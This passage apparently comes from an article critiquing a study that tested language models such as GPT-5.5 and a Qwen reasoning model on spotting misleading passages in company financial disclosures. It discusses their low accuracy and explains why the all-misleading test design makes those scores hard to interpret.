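Only the middle task resembles what an auditor faces before anyone has discovered the fraud. In the first task the model already had the corrected figures, and in the last it had a description of what the company had done. Even with that description, GPT-5.5 chose the right category out of five only about half the time. Always choosing "revenue timing", the most common category, would have been right in 37 per cent of cases.

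GPT-5.5 recognised about 12 of the 294 misleading passages. The best model, a version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that reasons before answering, recognised about 72. Larger or generally stronger models did not consistently do better. (The paper also reports F1 scores, but two models with the same accuracy on this task have scores of 0.039 and 0.078, so the researchers seem to have calculated them in different ways.)

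These results do not show that GPT-5.5 was nearly useless at judging the passages. Many were misleading because of what management had left out, and the model could not ask for documents or compare the passage with the accounts. An experienced partner might also have struggled with a paragraph that was accurate but incomplete, though the researchers did not test any auditors, so there is no human score for comparison.

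The larger problem is that every case in the first two tasks was misleading, just as every company in Johnson and colleagues' test of audit partners was fraudulent. A program that always answered "misleading" would score 100 per cent on both tasks. GPT-5.5's 4 per cent could mean that it flags almost nothing or that it flags only the worst cases. To find out which, researchers would have to add passages from honest companies and count the false alarms. They would also have to let the model ask for more evidence when it becomes suspicious, as an auditor does.
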